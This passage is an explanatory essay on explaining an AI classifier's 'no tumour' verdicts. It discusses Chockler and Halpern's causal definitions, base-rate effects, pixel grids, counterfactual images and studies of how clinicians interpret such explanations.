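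For "no tumour", we ask the same two questions: how often the chosen pixel values would lead to a negative verdict, and whether changing a set of pixels that includes one of them could change the verdict to "tumour".

### When almost every scan is healthy

The definition gives a strange result when the event is rare. Chockler and Halpern note that fewer than 1 per cent of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any one time.

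Suppose 1 per cent of the toy detector's scans show a tumour. Each tumour is a single bright square of 10 by 10 pixels, equally likely to be in any of the 91 × 91 = 8,281 possible positions, and healthy scans are completely dark. Darkening one pixel near the centre of every scan leaves the healthy scans unchanged and breaks up the 100 possible squares that contain it, or about 1.2 per cent of the tumours. The label is then "no tumour" with probability 0.9901. The necessity condition always holds, because we could create a tumour in any healthy scan by brightening this pixel and 99 of its neighbours. The single dark pixel is therefore a partial explanation with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.99$, and so is each of the other 9,999 pixels.

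Chockler and Halpern agree that one pixel is not a good explanation of why we believe there is no tumour. The high value of $\beta$ comes almost entirely from the rarity of tumours, because the label would be "no tumour" with a probability of 0.99 if we chose no pixels at all. The empty set fails only because the necessity condition requires at least one pixel. More generally, if a share $p$ of the scans show tumours and the chosen pixels rule out a share $s$ of those tumours, the probability of a negative verdict is

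$$1 - p\,(1 - s).$$

When $p$ is tiny, this is close to 1 even if $s$ is almost zero.

To fix this, Chockler and Halpern take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and require both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. Suppose half of these patients have a tumour. One dark pixel now gives a probability of only 0.506. To reach 0.99, the explanation has to rule out 98 per cent of the tumours. No pixel rules out more than 100 of the 8,281 positions, so this takes at least 82 pixels, spread over most of the scan. The explanation would then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, as they intended.

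There is a good argument for changing the population, since Halpern's definition was always relative to a set of situations, and people usually ask why a scan shows no tumour because somebody suspected one. The argument is weaker for screening programmes, where most people are healthy and nobody suspected a tumour. With a required $\beta$ of 0.99, the same classifier and scan would get an explanation of one pixel or of at least 82 pixels, depending on why the other patients had come to the hospital.

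The thresholds look more like a choice made to get the desired result. The definition doesn't determine how close to 1 is close enough. A strict threshold would work without the change of population, since a $\beta$ of 0.9999 in the original population also requires at least 82 pixels. Reporting $s$, the share of tumours that the marked pixels rule out, would be more informative. This share does not depend on how common tumours are, and a doctor can understand it without knowing the definition.

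### A grid of pixels

Chockler and Halpern suggest a simpler explanation for when doctors know the size of the smallest tumour. The explainer covers the scan with a net of pixels that cannot be part of a tumour, spaced more closely than the smallest tumour is wide. The toy detector's grid of 100 pixels is an example. No smaller set would work, because the scan divides into 100 separate squares, each of which needs a dark pixel.

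The right spacing depends on the tumour's shape. In a grid with a spacing of 10 pixels, the diagonal gap is about 14, so a round tumour almost 14 pixels across could fit between four neighbouring grid pixels. To catch every round tumour that is 10 pixels across, a square grid needs a spacing of 7, which takes 169 pixels.

A more serious difficulty is that a real network would probably still recognise a tumour with one dark pixel in it. The grid would then be good evidence for a doctor that the scan contains no tumour, but not sufficient for the classifier's verdict in Halpern's sense. Small patches would be more likely to work than single pixels, and Chockler and Halpern mention a grid of dark grey patches when discussing how to compute these explanations. They also acknowledge that the method depends on tumours being light in an MRI scan. It would not explain why a photograph contains no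 cat, because cats come in many colours. General knowledge can sometimes narrow the search, for example by excluding the sea when someone asks why a seascape contains no cat.

In 2024 Chockler and Halpern left a full implementation for later work. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) tested a later tool, nito, on several medical datasets. Nito computes an explanation template in advance from the model and the dataset, so it only has to project the template onto each new scan. This makes it practical for hospitals, and it also works with proprietary models. However, because the template is reused, a clearly healthy scan and one that the classifier nearly labelled "tumour" could get much the same explanation.

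At best, a grid rules out tumours at least as large and as bright as the explainer assumes, but readers could easily take it as proof that the patient is healthy. They might also believe that the classifier reached its verdict by checking those particular pixels, although a shifted grid would have been just as good.

### Suspicious regions

Chockler and Halpern expect an expert explaining a verdict of "no tumour" to point to the most suspicious regions of the brain, rather than go through all of it, and say why the suspicious features there do not indicate a tumour. They argue that their definition can produce a similar explanation. If we lower the required value of $\beta$, minimality leaves only the smallest set of regions that reaches the new value. We can also restrict $K$ to images in which everything outside the suspicious regions has a neutral colour. Within each region, the sufficiency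 condition identifies pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, and the necessity condition identifies pixels that would have to be different for there to be one.

This is more useful to a doctor than a grid, but it differs from what the radiologist does in two ways. First, lowering $\beta$ selects the places where tumours are most common among the patients in $K$, which may not be where this patient's scan looks odd. Second, the definition gives pixel values, whereas the radiologist would give a medical reason, such as that a bright spot is a blood vessel.

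The reasons matter because doctors may disagree about what a highlighted region shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that a lung-screening system had treated as diagnostically relevant, and agreed on the main label for only 12 per cent of them. Without a reason, a doctor may think the classifier found something wrong in a marked region when the mark was meant to show an area it had cleared.

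The unmarked regions can also mislead. If half of the suspected patients have a tumour and the required $\beta$ is 0.9, the explanation only has to rule out 80 per cent of the tumours. The sites of the other 20 per cent can stay unmarked, and a reader might think those are the safest parts of the brain.

Different colours could reduce the confusion. In a mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, green meant that the AI predicted no malignant tissue in an area, yellow meant a low probability of it and red a high one. Readers can then tell areas the system cleared from areas it flagged. However, a senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand, so the study is not evidence that an explainer could produce accurate ones.

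### Changing the scan until the verdict changes

An explainer can alter the scan, rather than mark it, until the classifier outputs "tumour". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, recommend this for negative verdicts in particular. The resulting counterfactual image shows what evidence would have changed the verdict. Sufficient subsets are found by masking parts of an image to locate the tumour, which reveals little when the classifier has not detected one.

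Most methods use a second neural network to draw the altered image. For example, in *VALD-MD*, Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator that follows text prompts and can turn a healthy chest X-ray into a diseased one or the reverse. Kelly and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another. If the altered image looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the generator caused this.

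Their own method does not use a generator. They first run ReX on scans that the classifier labels as diseased, and store the pixels that explain each label. For a scan with a negative verdict, the program then does the following:

1. It finds the most similar diseased scan and looks up the pixel values in its explanation.
2. It places a small rectangle on the new scan, at the position of the explanation in the diseased one. A clinician can also choose the position.
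3. It moves the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the stored values, and runs the classifier after each step.
4. If the label has not changed by the time the scan reaches a set limit on the total change, or the stored values run out, it tries again with a larger rectangle.
5. Once the label changes, it smooths the edges of the altered area.

The program always produces the same image for the same scan, and every change comes from pixel values that the classifier has already treated as evidence of disease.

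Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers. One was trained to detect brain tumours from 3,929 MRI slices from 110 patients, and the other classified skin lesions, with a dataset of 1,250 photographs. They used every image with a negative verdict (560 brain slices and 277 lesions), including those in which the classifier had missed the disease. A counterfactual counted as successful if it changed the classifier's label and stayed within a given distance of the original image.

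The best version used explanations that were sufficient by themselves and also necessary, meaning that masking them changed the label. On LPIPS, a distance measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, it succeeded for 85 per cent of the brain slices within a distance of 0.25, and for 67 per cent of the skin lesions within 0.48. Two existing generators did worse at short distances. One of them changed the verdict for most of the brain slices, but on two pixel-by-pixel measures none of its images stayed within even the largest distance allowed, which was greater than the distance between 99 per cent of pairs of images in the dataset. For skin lesions, the generators succeeded more often than the new method once larger changes were allowed.

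The comparison favours a method that makes the smallest change it can, while the generators are meant to produce a convincing picture of disease. Kelly and colleagues defend this choice because they want to audit the classifier, and for an audit a small change matters more than a realistic one. If a faint smudge that no doctor would call a tumour changes the verdict, the developers have found a fault. In one of their examples, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and the counterfactual showed a small change that would have made it output "tumour".

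Such an image is therefore a poor guide to what a tumour would have looked like in this patient. The change may be small only because the classifier is easy to fool, and the program normally copies the position of the change from another patient's scan. A reader may still conclude from the small change that the patient nearly had a tumour, or that the altered spot needs watching.

Realistic counterfactuals carry the opposite risk. A doctor who sees a convincing tumour in the altered scan may assume that the classifier would have detected a tumour like it, but no one can know this without running the classifier on that scan. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* altered patches of tissue in microscope slides and found that models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumours. If a hospital learns from such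 a test that its classifier misses tumours below a certain size, its doctors know which tumours a verdict of "no tumour" does not rule out.

### How clinicians read these explanations

Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their counterfactual images useful. Some evidence exists about other kinds of explanation, but most of it only partly concerns negative verdicts.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students. The participants judged each image alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. These are their average accuracies in per cent:

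| X-rays | No AI | With heatmap | With verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| Abnormal | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |

The heatmaps made almost no difference for normal X-rays and lowered accuracy for abnormal ones. This is weak evidence about explanations of negative verdicts, because participants saw each heatmap before they knew the AI's conclusion, so they couldn't tell whether a bright area explained "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers also deliberately chose an AI that performed poorly on clinical images, and it was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may explain why their own accuracy was so low.

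Doctors may also accept an explained verdict too readily. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which half trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested. The physicians preferred a written report combined with a box drawn around the relevant area. A normal scan has nothing to draw a box around, so the explanation would have to come entirely from the written report.

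*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed observations of clinicians reading negative verdicts. The study followed the introduction, at a Norwegian hospital, of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from three minutes of video of the infant's movements. Nine out of ten infants in the screening programme do not have the condition, so most verdicts should be negative.

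At first the system showed the clinicians only a percentage risk of cerebral palsy. It gave one infant a risk of 1 per cent, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked whether she could see what the model had based its estimate on, to find out if they were "thinking alike". The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video. The next infant's overall risk was 8 per cent, and the graph peaked near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which they dismissed because, although it can be a sign of cerebral palsy, it is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

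This is close to the procedure that Chockler and Halpern attribute to an expert radiologist, except that the system only located the suspicious moments and the clinicians supplied the reasons for dismissing them. This division seems sensible because the system did not have to give a medical reason that it might have got wrong. But the graph did not show which movements had raised the estimate, so although the clinicians noticed the fist, the model may have responded to something else in the same five seconds.

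It also helped when the clinicians and the system disagreed. For another infant, the system estimated a risk of 76 per cent after the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. The clinicians watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The study included only nine infants and three clinicians. It examined whether the clinicians trusted and used the system, not whether their diagnoses became more accurate. The clinicians also saw each estimate only after deciding on the infant's treatment. A doctor who saw "1 per cent" before watching the video might never replay the suspicious part.
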